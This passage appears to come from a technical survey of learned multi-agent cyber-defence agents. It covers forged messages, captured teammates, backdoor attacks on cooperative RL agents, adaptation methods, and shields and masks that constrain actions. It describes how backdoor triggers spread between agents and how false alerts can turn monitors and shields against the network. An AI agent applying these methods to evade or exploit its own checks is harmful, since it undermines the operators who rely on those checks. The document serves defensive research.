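A readable code could even make forged messages more useful to an attacker. In Singh and colleagues' hand-designed code, a warning about a machine counts as an indicator of compromise, which triggers recovery in H-MARL Expert. A forged warning could therefore make a defender rebuild a healthy machine of the attacker's choice, though nobody has tested this.

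A malicious message may do less damage in a larger team, or it may spread. *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that altered messages did less damage as the number of honest agents grew. But *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021) warns that coordination breaks down quickly once malicious messages propagate. The difference may depend on whether agents combine many independent reports or pass on what they receive.

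Each agent can defend itself by comparing incoming messages with its own observations and giving doubtful ones less weight, as in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023). However, the most useful messages report things the receiver can't observe, and these are the hardest to check. Digital signatures would stop outsiders from forging messages, but they wouldn't stop an intruder who has taken over an agent from signing false ones.

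### A captured teammate

A captured agent can keep working normally until a critical moment. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) calls such agents Byzantine, a term for components that fail while appearing to function. An intruder might capture an agent by taking over its software or, if the agent uses a language model, by hiding instructions in text it reads.

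The other agents are vulnerable because they learned to rely on this teammate. In the database example, agent B may have learned to wait because A always restores first. If A stops restoring, waiting becomes a mistake, even though B's observations and policy are intact.

Yu, Yan and Liu (2024), in *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put a backdoor into just one member of a team playing the combat game StarCraft. They trained it to act against the team and draw its teammates into mistakes when a trigger appeared. The trigger was a pattern of enemy behaviour over time, not a mark added to the observations. The attack succeeded 91.6% of the time, while performance without the trigger changed by only 3.7%. An intruder on a network could perhaps produce a similar trigger through a particular sequence of scans.

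Other experiments in games show how harm spreads from one agent to its team. In a pursuit game, *BLAST* (2025) found that all the clean agents earned less reward while their backdoored teammate was attacking. In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a hostile agent hid behind its team while the others fought and lost, then walked forward to be killed. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) explains that a hostile agent can mislead its teammates through its actions alone, without access to their inputs or parameters. CAGE 4 agents mostly defend their own zones, so a captured agent might harm its teammates less than it would in a game that demands close teamwork, but it would still have administrator rights over its own zone.

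Checking agents one at a time may not be enough to find a backdoor. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) describes an attack that splits a backdoor among several agents that share their policies as they learn. An honest agent that learns from all of them ends up with the complete backdoor, and each part is harder to detect than the whole.

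An attacker could trick a defender into removing a healthy agent. *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (2019) describes a hypothetical defender, Blue-17, that loses contact with its command server and asks two fellow agents for help. It judges the reply from one, Blue-23, to be invalid, and five seconds later it quarantines or destroys Blue-23's software. This response is sensible if Blue-23 is compromised, but an intruder who could corrupt only the reply would get Blue-17 to do the same to a healthy agent.

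The work on hidden Byzantine attacks avoids this problem by learning a team policy that keeps working without identifying the captured agents. So far this is a theoretical result for a central controller that chooses every agent's action, and a segmented network may not be able to support such a controller.

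## Adapting to new attackers and changed networks

A company's network changes whenever someone installs a server, and attackers change their methods. Researchers use "adaptation" for three different ways of coping with these changes.

| Approach | What it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| General policy: one fixed policy handles new cases | Varied training, and inputs and actions that fit any network | A new case falls outside what training covered |
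| Policy switching: a selector picks from several prepared policies | A policy for each type of attacker, and a way to recognise the type | The selector picks the wrong policy, or none of them fits |
| Further learning: training continues after installation | Data and rewards from the new situation, and time | The agent loses old skills, or an attacker corrupts the data |

A general policy would already have been trained against intruders like the one who moves slowly enough to keep the database agent's estimate at 0.15. A switching defender would recognise the slow pattern and switch to a policy that investigates weaker signs. A learning agent would lose to the intruder for a while and then change its behaviour.

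The choice matters to an owner with fixed protocols. The owner can test a general policy, or a whole set of prepared ones, before installing anything, because their weights never change. Further learning produces a policy that nobody has tested yet. (A change in the owner's priorities is a separate problem, since it can change the right action even when the attacker and the network stay the same.)

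### One policy for networks of different sizes

KEEP, the graph-based defender from CAGE 4, can run on networks of different sizes because it treats an action as a function that it can apply to any machine or link:

$$\pi(a \text{ on } v) \propto \exp f_a(h_v), \qquad \pi(b \text{ on } u\text{–}w) \propto \exp g_b(h_u \odot h_w)$$

Here $h_v$ is the vector that the graph network computes for machine $v$, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function $f_{\text{Restore}}$ is the same for every machine, and $g_{\text{Block}}$ is the same for every link between zones.

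King and colleagues tested how well trained policies transfer to new networks. In the simulator Yawning Titan, they trained each policy on one random network and then ran it, without retraining, on 50 others of the same size. A score of 1 means the attacker compromised nothing.

| Policy | 10 machines | 20 machines | 40 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional list of numbers | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
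| Graph network with a fixed place for each machine | 0.42 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Graph network that scores each machine separately | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| The same, plus a summary of the whole network | 0.82 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

So a graph network alone is not enough, because the version in the second row also reads the network as a graph but then puts the machines' vectors into a fixed order and learns that order. King and colleagues suspect that the flexible versions did best with 40 machines because the agent meets more varied situations in a larger training network.

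The 40-machine policy with the summary stayed nearly perfect on networks of up to 50 machines. Beyond that size, its score fell faster than that of the simpler version, which started slightly lower but handled large networks better.

King and colleagues then moved to CAGE 2, which has 13 machines and a single defender. On the original network, the flexible policies did slightly worse than the specialists. The better one had a total penalty of 60.1, compared with 54.6 for CardiffUni, the contest's winner. But when the researchers shuffled the order of all the machines, the flexible policies' penalties changed by less than 2%. The fixed-place version's penalty rose to 1,951, about the same as for an agent acting at random. Adding or removing one machine mostly made little difference. Both flexible policies struggled when the researchers added eight user machines, which nearly doubled the number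 of targets.

In a separate test of new attackers, King and colleagues slowed down CAGE 2's two scripted attackers so that they did nothing on about half of their turns. B-line knows the network and heads straight for the operational server, while Meander takes over each subnet completely before moving to the next. CardiffUni has one policy for each attacker and uses a hand-written rule to choose between them. Against the slow Meander, the rule chose the policy for B-line. In the worst case, CardiffUni's losses grew to about 21 times their usual size, even though the attacker acted less often than the one it had trained on.

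The graph-based policy did about as well as before or better against the slow attackers. However, King and colleagues ran this test with the fixed-place version, which fails when machines change order, so the experiment doesn't show that one policy can cope with new attackers and new networks at once.

KEEP still trains a separate policy for each of its five agents in CAGE 4. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes TERLA, which installs copies of a single trained agent in network segments of different sizes. Its graph network condenses each segment into a fixed-length summary, and the paper reports that this improves defence. The network's owner would have only one policy to test, but an attack that beats one copy would probably work against the others too.

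### Training against attackers that learn

A policy that fits every network can still fail against an attacker it did not face in training, as Trident's attacks on KEEP showed. One remedy is to train an attacker alongside the defender. The simplest version alternates between training an attacker against the current defender and training the defender against that attacker. Each new policy is a best response, meaning the policy that does best against a given opponent. However, this process can cycle through the same policies.

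Suppose the database has two copies, A and B, and its owner has one agent, which can guard only one copy at a time. An intrusion into the unguarded copy causes a loss of 10. If the agent always guards A, the attacker's best response is to attack B. If the agent then switches to B, the attacker goes back to A, and the cycle continues. Any fixed choice therefore loses 10 to an attacker who has worked it out. If the defender instead keeps both policies and picks one at random each time, with equal probability, the average loss is 5 whichever copy the attacker chooses.

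The double oracle algorithm finds such mixtures by building up a population of policies on each side. When reinforcement learning supplies the best responses, researchers usually call it policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, set out the loop:

1. Run every defender in the population against every attacker to estimate the results.
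2. Find the equilibrium, which is a pair of mixtures that neither side can improve on by changing its own.
3. Train a new defender against the attackers' mixture and a new attacker against the defenders' mixture, and add both to the population.
4. Repeat until neither newcomer does better than the existing mixtures.

The measure of success is exploitability, the most that either side could gain by switching to another policy. It is 0 at the equilibrium. If the database agent always guarded A while the attacker chose at random, the attacker would gain 5 on average by always choosing B instead, so the exploitability would be 5.

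The loop reaches an equilibrium of the whole game if the number of policies is finite and the best responses are exact. However, *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) calls computing an exact best response in a large network intractable. In *CyGym* (2025), a simulator built for such games, a player can act on any subset of the machines at once, and even 13 machines have 8,192 subsets. Reinforcement learning finds good responses but can miss the best one, so the loop may stop simply because training failed to find an attack that exists.

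The first step also takes a lot of computation, because twenty policies on each side make 400 pairings, and each pairing needs many simulator runs. Lanier and colleagues reduced the computation by simulating only the pairings that matter most to the equilibrium and predicting the results of the rest. On CyGym, and on a network of language-model agents, their method found the least exploitable mixtures when the fewest simulations were allowed.

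*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019) applied the double oracle to network defence, with a defender that keeps changing the network's configuration. Palmer, Swaby and colleagues extended the method in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (2025) so that several learning algorithms can each propose a best response. A poster from Frazer-Nash (2024) describes the defender this approach produces as a group of policies whose weights are set by the equilibrium, and reports that it was less exploitable in the simulator PrimAITE.

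All of this protects only against attacks that the simulator contains. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) point out that earlier experiments with learning attackers kept the attackers' list of actions fixed. A real attacker can acquire a new tool. Their October 2026 study addresses such changes in capability and grew out of two years of work on defenders that switch policies.

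### Switching policies with a behaviour tree

A behaviour tree is a chart of checks and actions that a program runs from the top at every step. Each part returns success, failure or "still running", which determines the part that runs next. A Sequence runs its branches in order and stops if one fails, while a Fallback tries each branch until one succeeds. Designers of game characters and robots use these trees because people can read them and add branches without rebuilding the rest.

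Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees*, built a CAGE 2 defender this way. Some branches contain neural networks, but the tree decides when each one runs. One step goes as follows:

1. A Fallback checks whether the current policy still suits the attacker. If it does, the check succeeds and the tree moves on. If not, the Fallback's other branch swaps in a different policy.
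2. The current policy chooses what kind of action to take: investigate, set up a decoy, or remove an intruder.
3. Each kind of action has its own branch, which starts by checking whether the policy chose it. Only the matching branch acts.

The check in the first step is a learned classifier that reads the last five observations and labels the attacker as B-line or Meander. The researchers trained it on 100,000 observations, using correct labels from the simulator. They also trained one policy against each attacker.

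To test the switch, they wrote an attacker that begins as Meander and changes to B-line at a random moment between steps 10 and 30, as an intruder might explore first and then strike. Over 1,000 episodes the defenders scored:

| Defender | Average score |
|---|---|
| CardiffUni, which identifies the attacker once, at the start | −32.03 |
| Behaviour tree with the learned classifier | −19.56 |
| Behaviour tree told the exact moment of the change | −17.84 |

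The classifier therefore captured about 88% of the benefit of perfect knowledge. That is a strong result on a narrow test. The attacker only switched between two behaviours that the classifier knew, and the classifier has to choose one of the two labels even when neither is right. This kind of mistake caused CardiffUni's collapse against the slow Meander. An attacker who understood the classifier could also imitate Meander to keep the wrong policy in place.

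### Noticing an unfamiliar situation

A defender that switches policies therefore needs some way to register that none of its labels fits. Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, added one to the tree. They first recorded a million steps against each attacker, noting the observation $s$, the defender's action $a$ and the next observation $s'$. During operation, a monitor treats a step as unfamiliar if

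$$\Pr\big((s, a) \to s'\big) \le \rho$$

where the probability comes from the records and $\rho$ is a threshold. If the step is unfamiliar, the tree restores the affected machine before doing anything else.

The monitor was very sensitive to the threshold $\rho$. With $\rho = 0$, it flags only steps that never occurred in the records. At this setting, it raised an alarm in 15 of 1,000 episodes against Meander and 1 of 1,000 against B-line, all counted as false alarms because neither attacker was new. With $\rho = 0.00001$, it raised an alarm in all 1,000 episodes against Meander and 782 against B-line. The researchers kept $\rho = 0$, which makes the monitor a lookup table of every step the defender has encountered. This is workable in CAGE 2, where the defender meets only a small part of the possible states. On a real network, a software update could continually produce unfamiliar steps.

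When the attacker changed from Meander to B-line, the monitor detected the change on the next step. The tree restored the machine, switched policy one step later, and encountered at most two unfamiliar steps per episode. Without the Restore, switching policy didn't help, because the network was already in a state that the new policy had never encountered.

The researchers then deleted the policy and the records for B-line, so that it became an unknown attacker. The monitor still detected the change promptly, but many more unfamiliar steps followed because the defender had no suitable policy to switch to. The paper's stated aim is to hand such cases to human experts, but in the experiment the tree kept restoring machines. An intruder who can deliberately cause odd-looking events could exploit this behaviour in the same way as false alerts.

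In a later version, described in *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Neema and colleagues (2026) trained a model to infer the attacker's last action and its target from two successive observations and the defender's own action. It was right 95% of the time against B-line and 78% against Meander, which chooses its targets more randomly. When no learned model fits the attacker, the tree saves the record for people to study. That record could later help train a new policy, but the inference model needs examples labelled with the attacker's true actions, which a company doesn't have for a real intruder.

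### Retraining against an attacker with new abilities

The October 2026 study addresses the case where no prepared policy is adequate. It moves the behaviour tree from the defender to the attacker. The researchers give a simulated attacker new tools, let it work out how to use them, and then retrain the defender. No component detects changes or switches policies during operation.

Two attacker actions were added to CAGE 2. One floods a machine with traffic so that its services stop working. The other is a stealthy break-in that monitoring detects 10% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary break-in. There was no script for using these actions well, so the attacker had to learn how to use them. CAGE 2's own rewards were little help, because the benefit of a diversion early in an attack comes only much later.

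The behaviour tree fills this gap by paying for progress. A Sequence leads the attacker through four stages, and the attacker's policy also receives the current stage as an input:

1. Flood at least three machines as a diversion. A Parallel node watches all the machines at once and pays for each one flooded.
2. Find a server in the enterprise subnet while keeping administrator access to a user machine, then break into the server.
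3. Do the same from the enterprise subnet to the operational server.
4. Carry out Impact there, again and again.

Potteiger and colleagues trained attackers like this against two defenders, CardiffUni and a CAGE 2 version of KEEP, whose policies stayed fixed. The table shows the share of steps on which the attacker disrupted the operational server. The scripted attackers, B-line and Meander, never disrupted it.

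| Attacker's actions | Against CardiffUni, ordinary rewards | Against CardiffUni, tree | Against KEEP, ordinary rewards | Against KEEP, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| With flooding | 4% | 61% | 0% | 43% |
| With stealthy break-in | 7% | 72% | 14% | 71% |
| With both | 24% | 67% | 15% | 63% |

In the first row, an attacker with no new tools disrupted the server on two steps out of three against CardiffUni, the winner of the contest. CardiffUni was weak because it had faced only two attackers before, not because attackers had changed. KEEP held out against the original actions, but the new tools defeated it.

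The researchers then retrained KEEP against a mixture of the learned attacker, B-line and Meander. They left out CardiffUni because its hand-written selector did not fit the training method.

| Attacker's actions | KEEP's score against the learned attacker, before | After retraining | Score against B-line after retraining (before: −14.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −42.1 | −35.9 | −17.8 |
| With flooding | −392.4 | −21.3 | −19.1 |
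| With stealthy break-in | −757.5 | −55.2 | −24.9 |
| With both | −894.1 | −39.7 | −21.2 |

Retraining removed nearly all the damage. Afterwards, the attacker disrupted the server on 8% of steps in the stealth-only case and never in the others. Retraining also worsened scores against the old attackers, which Potteiger and colleagues describe as a marginal change. It is marginal in points, at no more than 10, but KEEP's losses to B-line grew by between 19% and 67%, even though the retraining included B-line.

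The study completes only one round of the best-response loop. Nobody trained a new attacker against the retrained KEEP, so the near-zero figures show only that it can beat the attacker it practised against. The method also relies on people to learn of the new tool, model it in the simulator and design the tree's stages by hand. That is feasible for a technique that has appeared in a threat report, but it gives no protection on the first day an attacker uses the technique.

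### Learning on the live network

An agent that kept learning after installation could in principle close that gap. It would need a reward, which a real network rarely supplies, and it would have to experiment on machines that people are using. Du and Kiekintveld, who trained their defender directly on virtual machines, reduced the experimentation needed by using a model that separates the effects of the defender's actions, the users and the attacker, and estimates which type of attacker is present. But they excluded attackers who retrain against the installed defender and attackers who poison its training, and an agent that learns on a live network would face both.

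Learning can also erase what an agent already knows. The same weights store its responses to every attacker, so adjusting them for a new one can spoil the rest, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A standard remedy, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

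Here $\theta_i^*$ is the old value of weight $i$, $F_i$ estimates its importance for the earlier tasks, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) found that the penalty reduced forgetting but did not prevent it, and that tuning the settings hardly helped. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of learning algorithm on four parking layouts in turn, and report that the results were oversensitive to the training settings. Neither study involved network defence, but KEEP's weaker scores against B-line may be a mild case of forgetting.

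An agent retrained on the live network might forget how to respond to an attack that happens once a year, and the network's owner would find out only when the attack came. It is safer to retrain a copy of the agent away from the network, test it against old and new attackers, and install it only if it passes. This is slower, and the owner has to repeat the tests after every update. A separate component that checks each action against fixed rules would not need to change with each update, because its rules do not depend on the policy's weights.

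## Rules that forbid actions or fix their order

A separate component can check an agent's actions only after someone has written the owner's rules in a form that a program can evaluate. Few organisations have done this. According to the documentation for SOARCA, a tool that runs playbooks, security teams usually keep their planned responses as prose in PDFs, internal wikis or scattered emails.

### From a playbook to a condition

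*CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, published by the standards organisation OASIS in November 2023, defines a common format for these plans. (CACAO stands for Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations.) In a CACAO playbook, an action step specifies commands, the machines they apply to and the person or system that executes them. Other steps test a condition, repeat a branch, run several branches in parallel or call another playbook. Each step can specify which step follows if it succeeds, which follows if it fails, and a timeout after which it counts as failed.

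The owner of the two-copy database could write:

1. Check whether the other copy is online.
2. If it is, restore this copy. If the Restore has not finished within ten minutes, alert an engineer.
3. If it is not, ask an engineer what to do.

The timeout would reveal a lost order, such as the Restores that CAGE 4 silently discards when an agent is busy.

OASIS expects most playbooks shared in this format to need changes before another organisation can run them. SOARCA is still an alpha release for research and demonstrations, and according to its *Executable playbooks*, it supports only part of the standard.

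A playbook like this leaves a learned policy nothing to decide. To keep the policy, the owner can extract the playbook's prohibitions and let the agent choose among the remaining actions. "Never take both copies offline" then becomes

$$\Box\,\neg(\text{A offline} \wedge \text{B offline})$$

where $\Box$ means "at every step", $\neg$ means "not" and $\wedge$ means "and". A rule about order, such as "analyse a machine before restoring it", also needs a memory. The program can keep one extra bit for each machine, set it to 1 when Analyse finishes, and set it back to 0 after a Restore. It then permits a Restore only when the bit is 1.

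### Masking forbidden actions

The simplest way to enforce such a condition is an action mask, a list with a 1 for each permitted action and a 0 for each forbidden one. The program multiplies the policy's probabilities by the mask and rescales them to add up to 1:

$$\pi'(a \mid o) = \frac{m(a)\,\pi(a \mid o)}{\sum_b m(b)\,\pi(b \mid o)}$$

Suppose an agent would restore with probability 0.6, analyse with probability 0.3 and wait with probability 0.1. If the mask forbids restoring, the agent analyses with probability 0.75 and waits with probability 0.25.

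Masks can also improve performance. The restriction that improved HC-MARL's score by 242 points in CAGE 4 was a mask. But a mask that checks only the next action can fail to detect that the attacker can already force the defender to break the rule several moves later.

### Looking ahead with a shield

A shield checks each action against a model of how the network could develop afterwards. Suppose that one program controls both database copies and takes turns with an attacker. The attacker can break into one copy per turn or shut down a copy it already controls. The program can wait or restore one copy, which removes any intruder but keeps that copy offline during the attacker's next turn. The shield works backwards from the outage:

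1. If both copies are offline, the program has broken the rule.
2. If one copy is offline and the other holds an intruder, the program has lost, whoever's turn it is. The attacker can shut down the second copy before the first is back.
3. If both copies hold an intruder, the program has also lost. The attacker can shut one down, and restoring one takes it offline.
4. If one copy holds an intruder and it is the attacker's turn, the attacker can break into the other copy, which leads to the previous case.

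Suppose it is the program's turn and only copy A holds an intruder. Waiting leads to case 4 and restoring B leads to case 2, so the shield permits only restoring A. A mask that checked only the next step would permit all three actions, since none of them takes both copies offline at once.

The general procedure is the same. A state is lost on the attacker's turn if at least one move leads to a lost state, and on the defender's turn if every move does. The calculation repeats these two tests until it finds no more lost states. For each remaining state, the shield then stores the actions that avoid lost states.

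*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a software library that does this calculation once, before training. A pre-shield then gives the agent a mask before it chooses an action. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces any unsafe choice. This works with any learning algorithm but can distort what the agent learns from its rewards. For both kinds of shield, the developer must write the model and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. TempestPy lists every state individually, so it can handle only small models.

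If actions have uncertain results, the shield can calculate a risk for each one:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{\min}(s')$$

where $V_{\min}(s')$ is the probability of eventually breaking the rule from $s'$ even with the safest possible behaviour. The shield permits actions whose risk is below a threshold. If there are none, it falls back on the least risky.

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. If the owner accepts a 10% risk overall, two actions in a row with a 6% risk each would both pass the check, but together they carry a risk of 11.6%. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can both guarantee a limit on total risk and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose an incident is equally likely to start in zone 1 or zone 2, each zone has one action that is certain to break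 the rule, and the owner accepts a 50% risk. A policy that takes the bad action in only one of the zones is acceptable, but one that takes it in both always breaks the rule. Because a shield checks only the current incident, it has to block the action in at least one zone, which interferes with the acceptable policy that takes the action only there.

### When no agent can check the rule alone

If each copy has its own agent again, both agents might start the playbook at the same moment. Each sees that the other copy is online and begins a Restore. Both copies are then offline, even though both agents followed the playbook correctly.

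*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) opens with an example of the same form. Each agent either restores (1) or waits (0). The pairs (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) are safe, and (1,1) breaks the rule. A central shield that receives both agents' choices can permit all three safe pairs. If each agent instead has its own mask, which must be safe whatever the other agent does, neither may restore, so only (0,0) is permitted. A promise from B solves this, because A's mask can permit restoring if B's mask rules it out.

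The table shows the lowest average penalty each arrangement allows in the database example, for two pairs of estimates that the copies hold intruders.

| Arrangement | Both at 0.4 | A at 0.4, B at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Central shield, links working | 6 | 6 |
| Central shield, links down, all Restores blocked | 8 | 11 |
| Separate masks, no promises | 8 | 11 |
| B promises never to restore | 6 | 9 |

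A central shield is the most flexible option, but it depends on communication. When the links fail, it must either block every Restore or let the agents act unchecked and risk the 24-point outage. Promises work without messages, but agents bound by them cannot adjust now that B's copy looks worse. The agents could instead take turns by the clock, but each might then have to wait while an intruder was active.

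In Adalat and colleagues' method, a contract is a set of promises, one for each agent. The method certifies a contract if the promises together guarantee the team's rule and the agents, using separate masks, can keep them all from the starting state onwards. Each agent must also be able to work out its own mask from what it observes. The earlier *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) needed a fixed order in which each agent relied only on the promises of those before it. Adalat and colleagues' method checks the whole contract at once, which lets agents rely on each other's promises.

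Adalat and colleagues tested contracts on six simulated team tasks, none of them in cyber defence. In three of the six, separate masks without promises could not enforce the chosen rule. In one of these, two agents stand on plates to hold doors open while a third runs through. The runner may enter only because the others have promised to stay. During training, the system tries different certified contracts and favours those that earn more reward, but switches contracts only between episodes. If each episode were one incident, the team would have to keep its promises until the incident ended.

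A compromise is to use several shields that each cover a few agents. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), each shield replaces unsafe actions with a safe default, such as staying still. Using several shields suits rules about one part of a network, but if the database copies are in different zones, both agents still have to reach the same shield. CAGE 4 cuts off entire zones during missions, so an agent might lose its link to the shield when the team needs it.

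A captured agent causes trouble for both designs. If B's mask runs inside B, an intruder who controls B can ignore it and restore copy B while A is relying on the promise. A central shield can block that command if every command has to pass through it, but this makes the shield an obvious target, because whoever controls it can block the whole team.

### Certifying a network before training a defender

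A network's owner can run the backward calculation before building any agent. Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, call a network defensible if its starting state is not lost, which means that some defence can keep the rule against every attacker in the model. If the starting state is lost, no amount of training will produce such a defence, and training alone could never prove that none exists.

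The network has five machines: a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup. Each is clean, secretly compromised, known to be compromised, isolated or destroyed. The rule is that the database and the backup must never both be compromised or destroyed, and at least three machines must stay in operation. The attacker starts on the gateway and may use its Destroy action at most twice.

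With the turn order and the extra memory for the rules, this gives $5^5 \times 2 \times 6 \times 4 = 150{,}000$ states. The defender can keep to the rule indefinitely from 23,730 of them, including the starting state. Hsain and Almuhammadi changed one feature at a time, and every version was defensible. They then trained an attacker and a defender against each other, while the shield kept the defender within the rule.

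| Network | Defender actions the shield permits | Machines clean, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.8% | 53.9% |
| Many more connections | 70.7% | 22.7% |
| Forgotten VPN shortcut removed | 73.3% | 80.7% |
| No limit on Destroy | 46.3% | 47.5% |
| Only two machines must stay in operation | 81.8% | 77.9% |

The certificate is therefore weak evidence of how well the defence will work. In the second row, the defender never broke the rule, yet fewer than a quarter of the machines were clean. Removing one forgotten connection helped more than relaxing the rule.

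As worded, the rule also permits the database outage it was supposed to prevent. An isolated machine counts as neither compromised nor destroyed, so the defender could isolate both the database and its backup without breaking either part of the rule, as long as the other three machines stayed on.

The calculation took seconds, but it assumes that both sides know the full state, take turns and choose actions whose results are certain. The number of states also grows quickly with the number of machines. With 13 machines, the size of CAGE 2, the same method would have to handle about 59 billion states.

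### Permitted steps in an investigation

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use rules about order to stop a system from reacting before it has enough evidence. Their system, C-MADF, first learns a causal model from past network data, which is a graph of which events cause which others, such as a new process causing outgoing traffic. People supply a list of investigation stages, such as alert, evidence gathering, containment and resolution. The system permits a move between two stages if the list allows it and the causal evidence for the next stage is present. For example, it cannot go directly from an alert to "threat mitigated".

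Two policies then choose among 18 actions, with a mask that removes those the current stage does not permit. The blue policy earns reward mainly for stopping threats, and the red policy for opposing disruptive actions that lack evidence. (Red here is a cautious colleague, not an attacker.) If the two disagree too much, the system hands the decision to a person. It does the same if its Explainability-Transparency Score (ETS) is too low:

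$$\text{ETS} = w_1\,\text{Clarity} + w_2\,\text{Completeness} + w_3\,\text{Confidence}$$

Clarity is high when a few inputs account for the choice and small changes do not alter it. Completeness is high when, among other things, the system has encountered many similar situations. Confidence is high when the preferred action is well ahead of the others and the two policies agree. The ETS therefore measures how settled the system is more than how well a person would understand it, so an attack that resembles familiar harmless traffic could get a high score. Zhang and colleagues did not test the ETS with analysts.

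The researchers tested C-MADF on CICIoT2023, a public dataset of network traffic labelled as attack or benign. They compared it with three existing attack detectors and with versions of itself that each lacked one component.

| System | Attacks detected | Benign samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| C-MADF | 96.1% | 1.8% |
| Hybrid Weighted-XGBoost | 94.1% | 8.4% |
| BiLSTM | 91.5% | 9.7% |
| DUGAT-LSTM | 90.5% | 11.2% |
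| C-MADF without the causal model | 95.9% | 59.4% |
| C-MADF without the red policy | 96.3% | 21.2% |
| C-MADF without the blue policy | 97.2% | 25.1% |

The causal model made the largest difference, but each reduced version had a higher false-positive rate than all three ordinary detectors. The full system's low rate therefore depends on all its parts working together.

These figures measure only detection, because the dataset is a fixed recording and isolating a machine does not change what happens next. A system that isolated one infected camera and a system that shut down the whole building would get the same score if they flagged the same samples. The test therefore cannot show whether the permitted order of steps removes intruders in time or avoids outages.

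The test data also contained an unusually high share of attacks. The published figures imply about 85%, whereas successful attacks caused only about 0.01% of alerts in the SOC that Yang and colleagues studied. At 24,000 alerts a day, the low end for that SOC, wrongly flagging 1.8% of the other alerts would mean about 430 mistakes a day, compared with about 2,000 at a rate of 8.4%. C-MADF's improvement would still be valuable, but 430 unnecessary responses a day would be far too many to carry out automatically.

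C-MADF's rules are also weaker than a shield's. When the system is unsure about a causal link, it treats the rule as a warning, not a prohibition. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the expected number of wrong moves, and this limit depends on the quality of the learned model. If at most 2% of moves follow a false link, a 50-step investigation would contain at most one wrong move on average. They state that this proof is not a full verification.

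### What survives retraining

A shield is attractive for an agent that adapts mainly because it does not depend on how the policy works. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes shields as treating the policy as a black box. Let $W$ be the set of states that are not lost. In each state in $W$, the shield permits only actions that keep the network in $W$, whatever the attacker does next, so a network that starts in $W$ stays there under any policy.

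An owner could therefore retrain KEEP against a new attacker and put it back behind the same shield without proving the rule again. The rule would hold even if the new policy had a backdoor. The owner would still have to test how well the new policy defends the network, because the shield guarantees only the rule.

Heck and colleagues state that the guarantee holds "within the assumed model". In the model of the five-machine network, an attacker must compromise a machine before destroying it. If an attacker could stop an uncompromised machine's services by flooding it, as in the October 2026 study by Potteiger and colleagues, the certificate would no longer apply. Adding a server has a similar effect. KEEP can run on a larger network without retraining, but the shield needs a new model and a new calculation. With shielding, people therefore have to do some of the work of adapting by updating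 the model, rather than leaving it to the policy.

The shield also depends on accurate information about the network's state. In the turn-taking example, when only A holds an intruder, the shield permits no action except restoring A. If the intruder is in B, but monitoring misses it and a false alert points to A, the shield forces the program to restore A. The attacker can then shut down B while A is being restored, leaving both copies offline. An intruder who can produce the false alert can use the shield to cause this outage. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses teams whose members each see only part of the state, but no shield can correct for evidence that nobody has collected.

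Finally, actions must have the effects that the model assumes. In the Swedish cyber range, some commands failed while the agents treated them as successful. A shield that made the same mistake would check later actions against the wrong network state.

### When a rule blocks the right response

Even with a perfect model, a rule can be wrong for a new attack. Suppose a wiper is spreading towards both database copies, and the only way to save the data is to disconnect both. If the penalty for disconnecting them is 20 points, as in the database example, and the penalty for losing the data is 500, the rule "never take both copies offline" prevents the better choice. A rule that requires evidence before isolation has the same weakness against an attack that finishes before the evidence arrives. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their predefined stages limit C-MADF's response to unforeseen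 attacks, and suggest that analysts review new incidents and add steps to the list.

TempestPy's fallback to the least risky action would not help with the wiper. It applies only when every action is too risky according to the model, and waiting looks safe in a model that doesn't include the wiper.

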